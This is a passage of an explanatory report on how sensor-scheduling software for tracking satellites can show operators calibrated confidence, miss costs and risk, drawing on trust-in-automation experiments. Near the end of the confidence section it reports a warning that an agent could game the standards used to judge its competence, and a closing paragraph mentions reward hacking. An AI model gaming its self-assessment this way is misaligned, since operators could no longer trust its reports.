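The operator can see from the forecast that cloud may hide A from West, but not how likely West is to detect A or whether East would have a better chance. Software can calculate both probabilities. It has to label them clearly, because "90% confident" on a scheduling screen could mean that the observation is likely to succeed, that the search probably found a good plan or that the system's information is reliable.

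### Three meanings of confidence

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) separates these meanings in a framework for robots and software that assess their own competence. Outcome assessment is whether the task is likely to turn out well. Solver quality is whether the software's shortcuts in searching for a plan were good enough. Model validity is how closely the software's model of the world matches what happens. The framework also covers whether the software interpreted the user's intentions correctly and how it has performed on similar tasks.

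For Plan 1, the three give very different results.

| Meaning | In the example | What helps if it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | A has a 0.54 chance at West | Another telescope or time |
| Solver quality | Certain: no other plan scores higher | A longer search |
| Model validity | Poor on a cloudy night, because the formula omits weather | Better information, or a better formula |

A display could truthfully report 100 per cent confidence in Plan 1 if the figure measured solver quality, but the operator would probably read it as a prediction of how the night would go.

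In a simulation by Israelsen and colleagues, a delivery truck had to cross a road network without being caught by a pursuer. In one test, the planning software had not finished working out its strategy, and every simulated trip ended badly. The outcome score was correctly at its minimum, but the score alone could not show whether the roads were too dangerous or the planning was incomplete. A low chance of success on a telescope schedule is ambiguous in the same way. More computing time will not help if every site is cloudy, but it might if the search stopped before trying a clear site.

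The software needs different methods to estimate solver quality and model validity. For solver quality, Israelsen and colleagues compare the solver with a slower, trusted one, and train a separate model to predict how well the trusted solver would do on new tasks. For model validity, they propose comparing the model's predictions with what the system observes. A newly added telescope has no record of such comparisons, so the display should tell operators that the model is untested for that telescope.

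They also suggest reporting either all the results or only the lowest. The lowest is safer than an average, in which two good scores could hide a serious weakness. But an operator who sees only "low" cannot tell whether to move the observation, wait for a longer search or check the forecast, so a schedule display should list each result separately.

### Working out the chance of success

An observation in the example succeeds if the sky is clear and the telescope then detects the satellite. The sky at West has a 0.6 chance of being clear, and the telescope there has a 0.9 chance of detecting A in a clear sky, so the observation of A has a 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 chance of succeeding. B's chance is the same. Observing C from East has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of succeeding.

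Multiplying the three results gives 0.24, which would be the chance of detecting all three satellites if the observations were independent. But the observations of A and B both depend on the sky over West. If that sky stays the same from 21:00 to 21:30, the calculation should include the chance of clear sky only once, which gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.39. If cloud might come or go between the two slots, the chance is between 0.24 and 0.39.

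A shared cause makes both complete success and complete failure more likely. The chance that West misses both A and B is 0.41, almost double the 0.21 it would be if the two misses were independent. The chance of detecting nothing all evening rises from 0.04 to 0.08.

The same method gives the figures for Plan 2, in which East observes A, and West observes C and then B.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
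| Chance of detecting A | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Chance of detecting B | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Chance of detecting C | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Chance of detecting all three | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Chance of detecting none | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Average number detected | 1.89 | 1.80 |

Plan 1 is better on every measure of the whole evening, but it gives A, the most important satellite, a much worse chance. A screen with only one overall figure would therefore make Plan 1 look better. Whether A's gain under Plan 2 outweighs C's loss depends on the satellites' priorities, which these probabilities don't include.

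The chance that everything succeeds also becomes useless as a schedule grows. Suppose each of the 700 imaging sessions that De Vries and colleagues reported for one day had a 0.99 chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that all 700 succeed would be less than one in a thousand, even though the schedule is very good. Operators would find it more useful to see the expected number of misses, in this case seven, with a likely range, and separate probabilities for the observations they have marked as critical.

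A manoeuvre by the target can also make both telescopes fail together. An operator could give up C so that both telescopes can observe A at 21:00. If the two skies are independent, the chance that at least one telescope detects A is 1 − 0.46 × 0.28 = 0.87. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that A has manoeuvred and both telescopes will point at the wrong place, the chance of detection falls to 0.9 × 0.87 = 0.78. Software that applied the 10 per cent to each telescope separately would get 0.82, which is too high because it assumes that one telescope could still be pointing at the right place when the other is not.

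A short formula can't account for all the shared causes of failure in a real network, but software can simulate the schedule many times. For each simulated night, it chooses the weather at each site once and applies it to every observation there. It also chooses orbit errors and equipment faults once and applies them to every observation they affect. The share of simulated nights in which A succeeds is its estimated chance of success. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, used 100 simulations to assess a robot's prospects on each map. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* describes a case closer to sensor scheduling, in which an uncrewed aircraft assesses itself on a surveillance mission with several targets. Its self-assessments captured changes in its ability to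 achieve the most important outcomes.

A hundred simulated nights would be too few to compare the two plans. An estimate of 0.39 from that many nights can easily be wrong by 0.1, more than the difference between 0.39 and 0.35. With 10,000 nights, the likely error falls to about 0.01. Testing both plans on the same simulated skies also helps, because a stretch of cloudy nights then affects both.

### Checking stated probabilities against results

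Stated probabilities are calibrated if events given a 60 per cent chance happen about 60 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other value. A reliability diagram shows this by plotting the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of observations with that probability that succeeded on the vertical axis. Calibrated probabilities fall on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the system was overconfident.

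In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) fixed in advance how often their software's advice would be right. The software recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission. In every 100 missions, it labelled 50 recommendations "somewhat confident", which participants knew meant a 60 per cent chance of being correct, and 30 of them were correct. It labelled the other 50 "highly confident", meaning 90 per cent, and 45 were correct. On a plot of actual accuracy against stated confidence, both points therefore lie exactly on the diagonal, where the two are equal.

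The Brier score summarises the same record in a single number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so a perfect score is 0. A correct recommendation at 60 per cent adds (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 to the total, and an incorrect one adds (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. At 90 per cent the figures are 0.01 and 0.81. The total for the 100 missions is 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 + 45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 = 16.5, which gives a score of 0.165.

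Other ways of stating confidence would have produced different scores from the same 75 correct recommendations.

| Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for half the missions, 90% for the rest | Yes | 0.165 |
| 75% for every mission | Yes | 0.188 |
| 90% for every mission | No, overconfident | 0.210 |

A system that always states its average success rate can be perfectly calibrated and still not help the operator decide which observations to check. A system gets a better Brier score if it also separates the safer recommendations from the riskier ones. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a good Brier score does not mean the system performs its task well. For example, the scheduler for a telescope under permanent cloud could get a perfect score by predicting a zero chance of success every night.

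Combining records from different telescope sites can hide forecasting errors. Suppose a system gives every observation a 70 per cent chance of success, but 55 per cent succeed at West and 85 per cent at East. If each site makes half the observations, 70 per cent succeed overall, which matches the forecast even though it is wrong at both sites. Developers should therefore draw a separate diagram for each site and for different kinds of weather.

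Developers should count nights as well as observations. If a calibrated system gives each of 50 independent observations a 60 per cent chance of success, between 46 and 74 per cent of them will usually succeed. But if one telescope made all 50 on the same night, a single bank of cloud could ruin most of them, and developers would learn little more about the weather forecast than they would from one observation. For the same reason, developers need to check claims about a whole schedule separately. Even if every individual probability in Plan 1 were calibrated, the software could still get the probability of all three observations succeeding wrong by multiplying them as if they were independent, which gives 0.24.

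### Words, percentages, ranges and dots

Words are quick to read but can mean different things to different people. Conlon and colleagues' robot reported its confidence in reaching its goal as "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good". The words stood for a score that compared the simulated rewards above a threshold with those below it. That score is not a probability, but a reader could easily take "good" to mean a particular chance of success.

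Categories also hide differences that matter. If "moderate" covered everything from 50 to 75 per cent, A would be rated moderate at both West and East, although its chance is 54 per cent at one and 72 per cent at the other. Tatasciore and colleagues used words to save their participants mental effort, but taught them the matching percentages. A schedule display could show both the word and the percentage.

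They also review earlier experiments, in which the format made less difference than one might expect. Bisantz and colleagues (2005) found similar accuracy when people judged probabilities from words and from numbers. In studies published in 2017 and 2019, Bartlett and McCarley asked people to decide whether images contained more blue or more orange dots. An automated aid gave the strength of its evidence as a numerical rating, a percentage or a ratio such as 39:1. None of the formats improved how people used the aid's advice.

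None of these experiments tested ranges or dot plots, so the argument for those formats rests on what they can show. A range can show how uncertain a forecast is. If West's chance of clear sky might be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, A's chance there runs from 0.36 to 0.72. The top of that range only equals the 0.72 at East, so the uncertainty in West's forecast gives the operator no reason to prefer West for A. A full comparison would also need a range for East, because its forecast is uncertain too.

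A dot plot shows possible results as a number of equally likely cases. For Plan 1, each dot could represent one evening in 20, with the numbers rounded:

| Satellites detected | Evenings out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 3 | ●●●●●●●● |
| 2 | ●●●● |
| 1 | ●●●●●●● |
| 0 | ● |

The dots show that the operator is more likely to detect three satellites or one than the two suggested by the average of 1.89. This is because A and B are usually either both detected or both missed, depending on the sky at West. The plot doesn't show which satellites are missed, so it is more useful for judging the whole evening than for deciding about A.

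For that decision, a short text is probably enough:

> A has a 54% chance of detection at West and 72% at East (18:00 forecast). The search was complete. These figures do not allow for a manoeuvre by A.

The sentences keep the three meanings of confidence apart and let the operator compare the two sites directly.

### How people use confidence information

The best-known evidence that confidence displays help comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator, each of whom flew 28 approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised on how to respond. The half who saw a graph of the aid's current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice than the half who knew only its overall reliability. The pilots who saw the graph were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the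 aid's accuracy more precisely.

The aid's confidence was unusually informative. Tatasciore and colleagues note that the aid was right in 89 per cent of cases when its confidence was high and in only 25 per cent when it was low. Some pilots reported always rejecting low-confidence advice. This was a good rule because most of that advice was wrong, although it also meant rejecting some correct advice.

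The rule would work badly for telescopes, because West can be the best site for A even when the chance there is low. A might have a 30 per cent chance at West and 10 per cent everywhere else. An operator who rejected every observation below 50 per cent would then give up the best available chance.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested a less extreme difference with 131 students, who each chose vehicles for 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it. Participants had 25 seconds to accept the software's recommendation or choose the alternative. The software was right 75 per cent of the time. Only 67 students saw its confidence, which was either 60 or 90 per cent.

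Showing confidence made no overall difference to accuracy, decision time, workload, trust or ratings of usability. The students did use it, however:

| | Software 60% confident | Software 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Incorrect advice rejected | 74% | 64% |

High confidence made people more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong, but did not significantly change their ability to tell good advice from bad. More detailed explanations did not alter this pattern.

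Combining these rates with the number of missions of each kind shows that when the software was 60 per cent confident, the students chose the right vehicle about 82 per cent of the time, far more often than if they had always accepted its recommendation. When it was 90 per cent confident, they were right about 88 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had never overruled it.

The confidence display may have added so little partly because the students could check the recommendations themselves, and had chosen correctly in over 80 per cent of the practice missions they did without help. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest another reason: graded alarms, which distinguish a possible problem from a probable one, have helped people who had a second task to do at the same time and perhaps felt they had less time to check. A telescope operator who has hundreds of observations to review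 and cannot redo the scheduler's search may be closer to that situation, but no experiment has tested this with telescope operators.

Robot experiments offer more support. McGinley and Ahmed, in *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, summarise a study in which 255 online participants supervised the delivery truck and decided, in each of 30 cases, whether to send it. They gained one point for a successful delivery, lost one point if the truck was captured and lost a quarter of a point for keeping it at home. Each participant saw the truck's outcome assessment, its solver quality, both or neither.

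With these rewards, sending a truck with success probability *p* earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, so it is worth sending whenever *p* is above 0.375. A participant who required at least an even chance of success would refuse too often. Seeing either or both reports strongly improved total scores, increased trust less strongly, and barely changed decision time, though McGinley and Ahmed give no effect sizes. The task closely resembles accepting or rejecting an observation, because participants could not drive the truck themselves.

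In Conlon and colleagues' experiment, each of 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a map with hidden craters, and could drive it, let it drive itself or abandon the task. Participants failed significantly less often when the robot reported its confidence than when it reported nothing. They also abandoned more tasks, perhaps because they took low reported confidence as a sign that the map was difficult, so some of the avoided failures may have become abandoned tasks. The analysis treated the results of 904 tasks as independent, although each participant did several, so the finding is probably less certain than it looks.

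Trust rose slightly in the same experiment, but not significantly, which is no failure for a display meant to calibrate trust.

In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), participants diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with an AI assistant called Daphne. It described the likelihood of each diagnosis in qualitative terms in one session, and gave numbers and a detailed justification in the other. Participants performed worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the more detailed version was particularly helpful in those cases. Because Daphne gave the numbers and the justification together, the study cannot show which of them helped.

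### When the stated confidence is wrong

A scheduler that did not account for the weather could still display a probability. It would give A a 90 per cent chance at West and 80 per cent at East. Both figures are too high and rank the sites in the wrong order, since the real chances are 54 per cent at West and 72 per cent at East. Even an operator who compared the displayed figures carefully would repeat the scheduler's mistake and keep A at West.

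Tatasciore and colleagues warn of this problem when automation misses information or has no access to it. The students in their study caught incorrect advice less often when the software reported high confidence, even though they had the information to check it. A telescope operator who cannot see what the scheduler left out might catch fewer of its errors.

Past results would eventually reveal the mistake. Over 50 nights with the same forecast, a stated 90 per cent implies 45 detections at West, but the actual average would be 27. Lowering the displayed figure to West's long-run average would fix the reliability diagram, but the figure would still be the same on clear and cloudy nights, so the system needs to include the forecast in its calculation.

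Confidence that is too low is harder to detect. If the software exaggerates the risk of cloud, operators may cancel observations that would have worked, and a cancelled observation leaves no result to check the estimate against. Letting some low-confidence observations go ahead, when little would be lost if they failed, would show whether the warnings are justified.

Conlon and colleagues tested unreliable confidence directly by having some participants work with a robot whose reports were chosen at random, to imitate a machine that assesses itself badly. But they left this group out of their statistical tests of failures and trust, so those results do not show how much harm a false report does compared with no report.

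Israelsen and colleagues compare unjustified machine confidence to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. In their framework, low model validity is a reason to doubt a high predicted chance of success. This offers only some protection, because most of the software's evidence still comes from its own model. They also warn that an agent could learn to exploit the standards used to judge its competence. A scheduler rewarded for high confidence might fill the night with bright, easy satellites and avoid the faint one that the mission needs.

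As a further safeguard, they describe recalculating when events turn out very differently from the predictions. If East reports thick cloud on an evening given a 90 per cent chance of clear sky, the software should update the probabilities for every remaining observation at that site. For some observations, such as those that rely on MACHINA's first orbit for a new object, the software may have no sound basis for estimating the chance of success. The display should then show "chance of success not estimated".

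## Showing what a missed observation would cost

Under Plan 1, satellites A and B each have a 54 per cent chance of detection. An operator with time to deal with only one of them cannot tell from those figures which to choose. Missing B might waste a few minutes of telescope time, while missing A might mean losing track of the satellite. Operators told Fitzgerald and colleagues that missed observations are routine and can often wait for the next scheduled attempt. A display that shows only probabilities draws attention to the observations most likely to fail, and many of those will be of objects that a telescope can easily pick up the following night.

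The consequences of a missed observation depend on how long the object's predicted position stays accurate enough to point a telescope, when the next chance to observe comes, and how much work it would take to find the object again. A miss requires little more than a repeat observation if the next chance comes while the prediction is still accurate enough, but otherwise someone has to search for the object.

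Suppose A changed its orbit this afternoon. Its predicted position will be good only until 03:00, and neither telescope can see it again until 21:00 tomorrow. By then it could be anywhere in a patch of sky 6 degrees by 10. A telescope that sees one square degree at a time needs 60 pointings to cover that patch, and at two minutes each the search takes 120 telescope-minutes. B and C have settled orbits, and their predicted positions will be good for about three days. If a telescope misses either one, repeating the observation tomorrow takes 10 telescope-minutes from other targets.

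The observing time needed to recover from a miss can change during the night. If another day's wait doubled both sides of A's patch, the search would take 480 minutes. If a third telescope could try for A at 01:00, before the prediction expires, with a 70 per cent chance of success, the average observing time needed after a miss at 21:00 would fall to 10 + 0.3 × 120 = 46 minutes.

### How long a prediction stays good

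Harris and colleagues call this period the shelf life of an orbit estimate. Imagine two lines from a telescope, one to the object's predicted position and the other to its true position. The angle between them changes as the object moves and the error in the estimate grows. The shelf life ends when the angle first exceeds half a degree. If p̂(t) is the line to the predicted position at time t and p(t) is the line to the true one, then:

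θ(t) = arccos [ p̂(t) · p(t) / ( |p̂(t)| |p(t)| ) ]

shelf life = the smallest t for which θ(t) > 0.5°

The limit of half a degree reflects a typical field of view of about one square degree. An object expected at the centre of the image may fall outside the frame if it is more than half a degree from its predicted position. Half a degree is about 9 kilometres for an object 1,000 kilometres away, but about 310 kilometres for one in the geosynchronous belt, directly above the telescope. A distant object can therefore be much further from its predicted position and still appear in the image.

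How long an estimate stays usable also depends on where the telescope is. Harris and colleagues calculate a local shelf life for the site that made the original observations, and a global one for a point on the ground directly beneath the object's estimated position. The global shelf life is meant to show how long any site in the network could use the estimate. It is only an approximation, because an error purely in the object's height doesn't change where the object appears from directly below, but can shift it a lot when seen from a site off to one side.

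Harris and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a stable estimate should last at least 24 hours. Many satellites come back into view of the same telescope the next night, so an estimate that only just meets this standard can last through about one missed night. A second consecutive miss is therefore more serious than the first, even if the satellite's priority has not changed.

Shelf life comes from the framework that Harris and colleagues used to test MACHINA in simulation. The framework is meant for testing complete sensor-scheduling systems before anyone relies on them. Developers can repeat a rare event exactly, or replace one component with an idealised version to see whether the original was causing a problem. They also know each object's true orbit because they created it.

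Operators do not know the true orbit, so their software can only estimate shelf life. It can do so by generating many orbits that fit the measurements and finding when, say, a tenth of them put the object more than half a degree from its predicted position. This method requires a sound estimate of the orbit's uncertainty, which MACHINA does not produce for its first orbit of a new object.

The framework can test such uncertainty estimates with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures an error relative to the stated uncertainty. In one dimension, an error of 50 kilometres with a stated standard deviation of 10 kilometres gives a distance of 5. Harris and colleagues expect every distance to be within 3 if the system has described its uncertainty correctly. That limit is too strict for a full orbit, which takes six numbers to describe. Even if the errors were normally distributed and the system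 described their uncertainty perfectly, about one distance in six would exceed 3.

Software can also check the predictions against past observations by comparing each predicted direction with where the telescope found the object. But that record would leave out objects that telescopes failed to find, so the predictions would look better than they were.

### The expected cost of the two plans

The expected loss from an observation, in telescope-minutes, is the chance of missing it multiplied by the loss if it is missed. Adding up the expected losses for all the observations in each plan gives that plan's average loss for the evening.

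| Satellite | Cost of a miss | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0.46 × 120 = 55.2 | 0.28 × 120 = 33.6 |
| B | 10 | 0.46 × 10 = 4.6 | 0.46 × 10 = 4.6 |
| C | 10 | 0.19 × 10 = 1.9 | 0.46 × 10 = 4.6 |
| Total | | 61.7 | 42.8 |

Plan 1 detects more satellites on average and is more likely to detect all three, but its expected cost is 18.9 minutes higher. Plan 2 is more likely to miss C but less likely to miss A, and missing A costs twelve times as much.

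The totals depend on assumed costs, so the operator needs to know how much those costs could change before the other plan had the lower total. The cost of missing B does not affect the comparison because B is equally likely to be missed under both plans. Plan 2 has the lower total whenever missing A costs more than 1.5 times as much as missing C.

| Cost of missing A | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Cheaper plan |
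|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 61.7 | 42.8 | Plan 2 |
| 46 (another telescope can try at 01:00) | 27.7 | 22.1 | Plan 2 |
| 15 | 13.4 | 13.4 | Tie |
| 10 | 11.1 | 12.0 | Plan 1 |

The choice would stay the same even if the estimate of 120 minutes were several times too high. It is more sensitive to a mistake about C. If C had also manoeuvred, and missing it would also cost 120 minutes, Plan 1 would have the lower cost, at 82.6 minutes compared with 93.4 for Plan 2. An interface could report this as "Plan 2 costs less unless missing C would cost more than 80 minutes", which an operator can judge without knowing the exact costs.

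Costs can also favour a plan that the scheduler would never propose. If the operator gives up C and points both telescopes at A at 21:00, the chance of missing A falls to 0.13, assuming that sky conditions at the two telescopes are independent. The expected cost is about 30 minutes, including 10 for the certain loss of C. The scheduler's formula gives this plan 6.3 points, against 8.1 for Plan 1, because observing A a second time adds nothing to the score.

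### What an average can hide

Under Plan 2, repairs would take 20 minutes or less of telescope time if East detects A, which has a 72 per cent chance, and at least 120 minutes if East misses it. Repairs would not take 42.8 minutes on any evening, so an operator who reserved 43 minutes would have too much time on most evenings and far too little on the rest.

An average can also make very different risks look the same. An observation with a 50 per cent chance of failing and losing 10 minutes has the same expected loss, 5 minutes, as one with a 1 per cent chance of failing and losing 500 minutes. The network can absorb a 10-minute loss, but a 500-minute loss could use up most of a telescope's night.

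Shared causes of failure can make severe losses more likely without changing the expected loss. Plan 1 loses 61.7 minutes on average whether or not A and B depend on the same cloud. If they do, the chance of losing 130 minutes or more in an evening rises from 0.26 to 0.42. A display should therefore show the chance of a severe loss beside the average.

Telescope-minutes also do not measure the harm to the mission. Losing track of an object for a day may matter little if it is debris, but a great deal if it is approaching a valuable spacecraft. An object's priority may reflect that harm, but not how hard the object would be to find again. A high-priority satellite may be easy to find because it never manoeuvres, while a low-priority one may be hard to find after a single miss.

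A short message could keep these facts separate:

> A has a 46% chance of being missed at West. Its predicted position is good until 03:00, but the next chance to observe it is at 21:00 tomorrow. Finding it again after a miss would take about 120 telescope-minutes. Moving A to East cuts the chance of a miss to 28%.

### Ranked lists and risk matrices

A list sorted by expected cost would put A first at 55.2 minutes, then B at 4.6 and C at 1.9. With hundreds of observations to review, the operator could start at the top and stop when she ran out of time. But this order would give rare, severe losses little prominence, since the observation with a 1 per cent chance of costing 500 minutes would rank just above B. The operator should therefore also be able to sort the list by the cost of a miss.

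The most useful list for deciding what to do may be one that ranks risks by how much loss the operator can still avoid. She can do nothing about B, because East is closed when B is visible, but swapping A and C saves 18.9 minutes. This order would keep her from spending time on serious risks she cannot change, although the software would have to solve the schedule again to calculate each saving.

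A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, usually coloured from green to red. It is quick to read and distinguishes a rare disaster from a frequent nuisance. The main objection is that the bands discard information that can decide the choice. For example, a matrix might label every chance of failure below 25 per cent "low", every chance from 25 to 50 per cent "medium" and anything higher "high", and label every cost of 100 minutes or more "severe".

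| Satellite | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Medium chance, severe cost | Medium chance, severe cost |
| B | Medium chance, minor cost | Medium chance, minor cost |
| C | Low chance, minor cost | Medium chance, minor cost |

The matrix does not show the fall in A's chance of failure from 46 to 28 per cent, because both figures are "medium". C moves up a band, so Plan 2 looks worse on the matrix, even though its expected cost is about a third lower.

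A matrix can also rank observations in the wrong order. A 26 per cent chance of losing 120 minutes is rated medium for likelihood and severe for consequence, with an expected loss of 31 minutes. A 24 per cent chance of losing 480 minutes is rated low and severe, which is milder overall, even though the expected loss is 115 minutes. Moving the category boundaries would fix these cases but cause the same problem for other observations. Plotting each observation's actual numbers as a point on the same two axes keeps the quick overview and avoids both errors.

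### Alerts and alarm fatigue

A list helps operators before the night begins, but they may need to respond to a miss at 21:00 within minutes. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest alerts when missed detections exceed thresholds that the operator sets, with information about where the object might now be. Detachment 1's drawing relied on operators to mark critical observations in advance. Software could propose some of those marks using a simple rule that raises an alert if the object's predicted position will expire before the next chance to observe it. In the example, missing A would trigger an alert six hours before the prediction expires, while missing B or C would not trigger one.

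The same rule would improve the proposed alert for several misses in a row, because the time left before a prediction expires is a better threshold than the number of misses. If a prediction lasts three days, three misses in one night may do little harm, but three misses on successive nights could let it expire.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alerts that needed no action. It can develop even when the alerting rule is fairly accurate, if serious cases are rare. Suppose 7 of 700 observations in a day would be serious to miss. A rule that flags all 7 and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the others produces about 42 alerts, of which only one in six matters. The operator may reasonably start to assume that the next alert is false.

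*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of research methods, distinguishes reliance, in which the operator leaves the automation alone, from compliance, in which she acts on its recommendation or alert. An operator tired of false alerts may stop acting on them but still rely on the scheduler for everything else. The review treats a fast response as a sign of trust and a slow one as a sign that the person wants to check the alert first. In a control room, a slow response could also mean that the operator was busy, so developers should record what she did as well as how long she took.

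Several measures would reduce the number of alerts. When a bank of cloud over West spoils a dozen observations, the system should send a single message naming the few that need another telescope. When an operator changes a threshold, the interface could show how many alerts the new setting would have produced last week and how many needed action. Grading alerts by urgency, which has helped people in some experiments, would let operators leave the less urgent ones until they have time.

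The wording of an alert also matters. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants supervised uncrewed vehicles with an automated adviser. When their trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. These messages did not make their decisions more accurate. A telescope alert that only reads "check this observation" might do no better. An alert such as "A missed at West; prediction expires at 03:00; no later chance scheduled" gives the operator something specific to act on.

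### How people respond to higher stakes

Showing operators how serious a failure would be should help if they check more carefully when more is at stake. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* summarises theories that predict they will, because people pay more attention to information they expect to be more useful for their goals. Experiments partly support this prediction.

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with help from an imperfect adviser. A financial incentive made some decisions riskier than others, and participants could check the advice with a calculator for a small penalty. On high-risk decisions, they reported a higher workload, but they also checked more often and were more likely to reject incorrect advice, as a designer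 would hope.

A virtual-reality experiment varied the stakes using height instead of money. Its 65 participants crossed a ramp to repair equipment, either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground, and the ramp broke if they had chosen the wrong protective coating. An automated aid gave one group a complete diagnosis and a recommended coating, and gave the other only a partial diagnosis. The group with complete advice checked more instruments at 70 metres than at half a metre, and took 42.6 seconds per trial instead of 38.7. Some of the delay may have come from walking more carefully, since the other group also slowed slightly. Participants' ratings of their trust in the aid did not differ with height.

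Even at 70 metres, the group with complete advice checked less than the other group. The aid was always right, so the experiment cannot show whether extra checks would have caught any mistakes. The researchers excluded three people who never checked, which removed the most extreme cases of reliance.

The largest changes come from a driving simulator study. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people supervised an automated car while watching videos, first in a low-risk drive and then in a high-risk one.

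| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took control | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of looking time spent on the videos | 42% | 27% |

These drivers trusted the car less, relied on it less and monitored it more, but the cause is uncertain. The high-risk drive combined heavy rain, four slight swerves and a warning that half of the participants' pay depended on their driving. The swerves added danger, but they were also evidence that the automation was unreliable, which could itself have lowered trust. In a third drive without the added risks, stronger swerves reduced trust by about a third. The order of the drives could also have mattered, because the low-risk drive always came first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this would have worked against their result, since trust usually grows with experience.

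A newer experiment on vehicle missions found no such effect. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, labelled each mission's risk "Low" in blue or "High" in red, and told 73 students that mistakes on high-risk missions would reduce their bonus more. On a third of the 150 missions, the students could choose to see a fuller explanation of the advice. They did so on 37 per cent of low-risk missions and 40 per cent of high-risk ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The stakes also made no difference to accuracy, decision time or how often the students rejected incorrect advice. Difficulty did influence their choice to see the explanation. They rated the missions where they requested it 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, against 3.9 for the others.

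The weak incentive may be part of the reason, since the maximum bonus of 30 Australian dollars averages 20 cents per mission. However, Loft and colleagues also used money and did find an effect. People may also be unable to tell from a coloured label what to look for. Both experiments tested participants on simulated missions, and neither showed them consequences in the terms a telescope operator would use, such as search time or the wait for another chance.

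A risk display can also raise trust without making it better calibrated. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* tested different levels of accuracy in a tool for decisions about hazardous aviation weather. Average trust was 4.02 in the baseline group, 4.57 with moderate support and 4.58 with high support. People trusted the moderate and high versions almost equally, although the researchers had expected trust to rise with the tool's accuracy.

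Fuller explanations may even weaken a warning about high stakes. In the experiment by Loft and colleagues, fuller explanations reduced checking and removed the extra time that people otherwise took over high-risk decisions, without making those decisions more accurate. If a schedule display marks A as high-stakes and then adds that West gives the better image, the operator may accept the plan sooner than if she had seen the warning alone. Putting the forecast and the chance at East beside the warning would give her the two facts she needs to question the plan.

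## Checking the schedule against the operator's goals

The operator can now see that cloud could cause the sensors to lose A under Plan 1, and that finding A again would take substantial resources. The scheduler still ranks Plan 1 first, and the ranking is correct under its formula. A plan can earn the highest score and still be wrong for the mission if somebody entered the goal incorrectly, if the formula leaves out something that matters, or if the goal changed after the software made the plan. Each problem needs a different fix, so the operator has to find out which one she has.

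### High scores for the wrong plan

One ambiguous word in a goal can let a schedule meet the request without meeting the operator's need. In *Overcoming bias in Tasking Interfaces*, Reed asks whether images taken at 23:59 and 00:05 satisfy a request for daily coverage on two days. They do by the calendar, although they are only six minutes apart. If the next image comes at 23:59 on the third day, the target goes unobserved for almost 48 hours. An operator who asks for a daily look at a satellite probably wants no gap much longer than 24 hours, because its predicted position may not stay accurate for two days.

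In the two-telescope example the goals are right, but the formula has no term for weather. Multiplying each priority by the chance of success, instead of by image quality, gives the expected priority-weighted success of each plan:

Plan 1: 5 × 0.54 + 2 × 0.54 + 2 × 0.81 = 5.40

Plan 2: 5 × 0.72 + 2 × 0.54 + 2 × 0.54 = 5.76

Plan 2 now ranks higher with the same priorities. A scheduler that used this formula would have proposed it without help from the operator.

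The goal can also change. Suppose the scheduler made its plan at 18:00, and at 20:40 the commander learns that C is approaching a valuable spacecraft. If C's priority should now be 10, Plan 1 is better, at 11.88 against 10.08 for Plan 2, because it gives C the better chance. An operator who had switched to Plan 2 because of the cloud would need to switch back. The display should therefore show when somebody last confirmed each priority.

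*Predictive Sensor Tasking and Decision Support for Space Situational Awareness* (Jaunzemis, 2018) simulates a less obvious mismatch. A satellite's engine explodes as it tries to leave low orbit, and the scheduler must identify the cause. A simple version of the scheduler always chose the observations expected to reduce uncertainty most. The telescopes soon found debris, which could have come from an explosion or a collision. After ruling out the other collisions under consideration, the scheduler concluded that the satellite had hit the one remaining object. This conclusion was wrong, even though the scheduler had reduced uncertainty as its formula required. Jaunzemis's own method, which gives equal effort to evidence for and against each explanation, found that object intact in its normal orbit.

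*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that even small errors in a reward function can lead to unintended behaviour, called reward hacking or specification gaming. Building users' needs into the reward function from the start would prevent some of these errors. Langheim (2024) describes a joint project to do this for automated sensor management and calls it challenging.

### Surprising schedules at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

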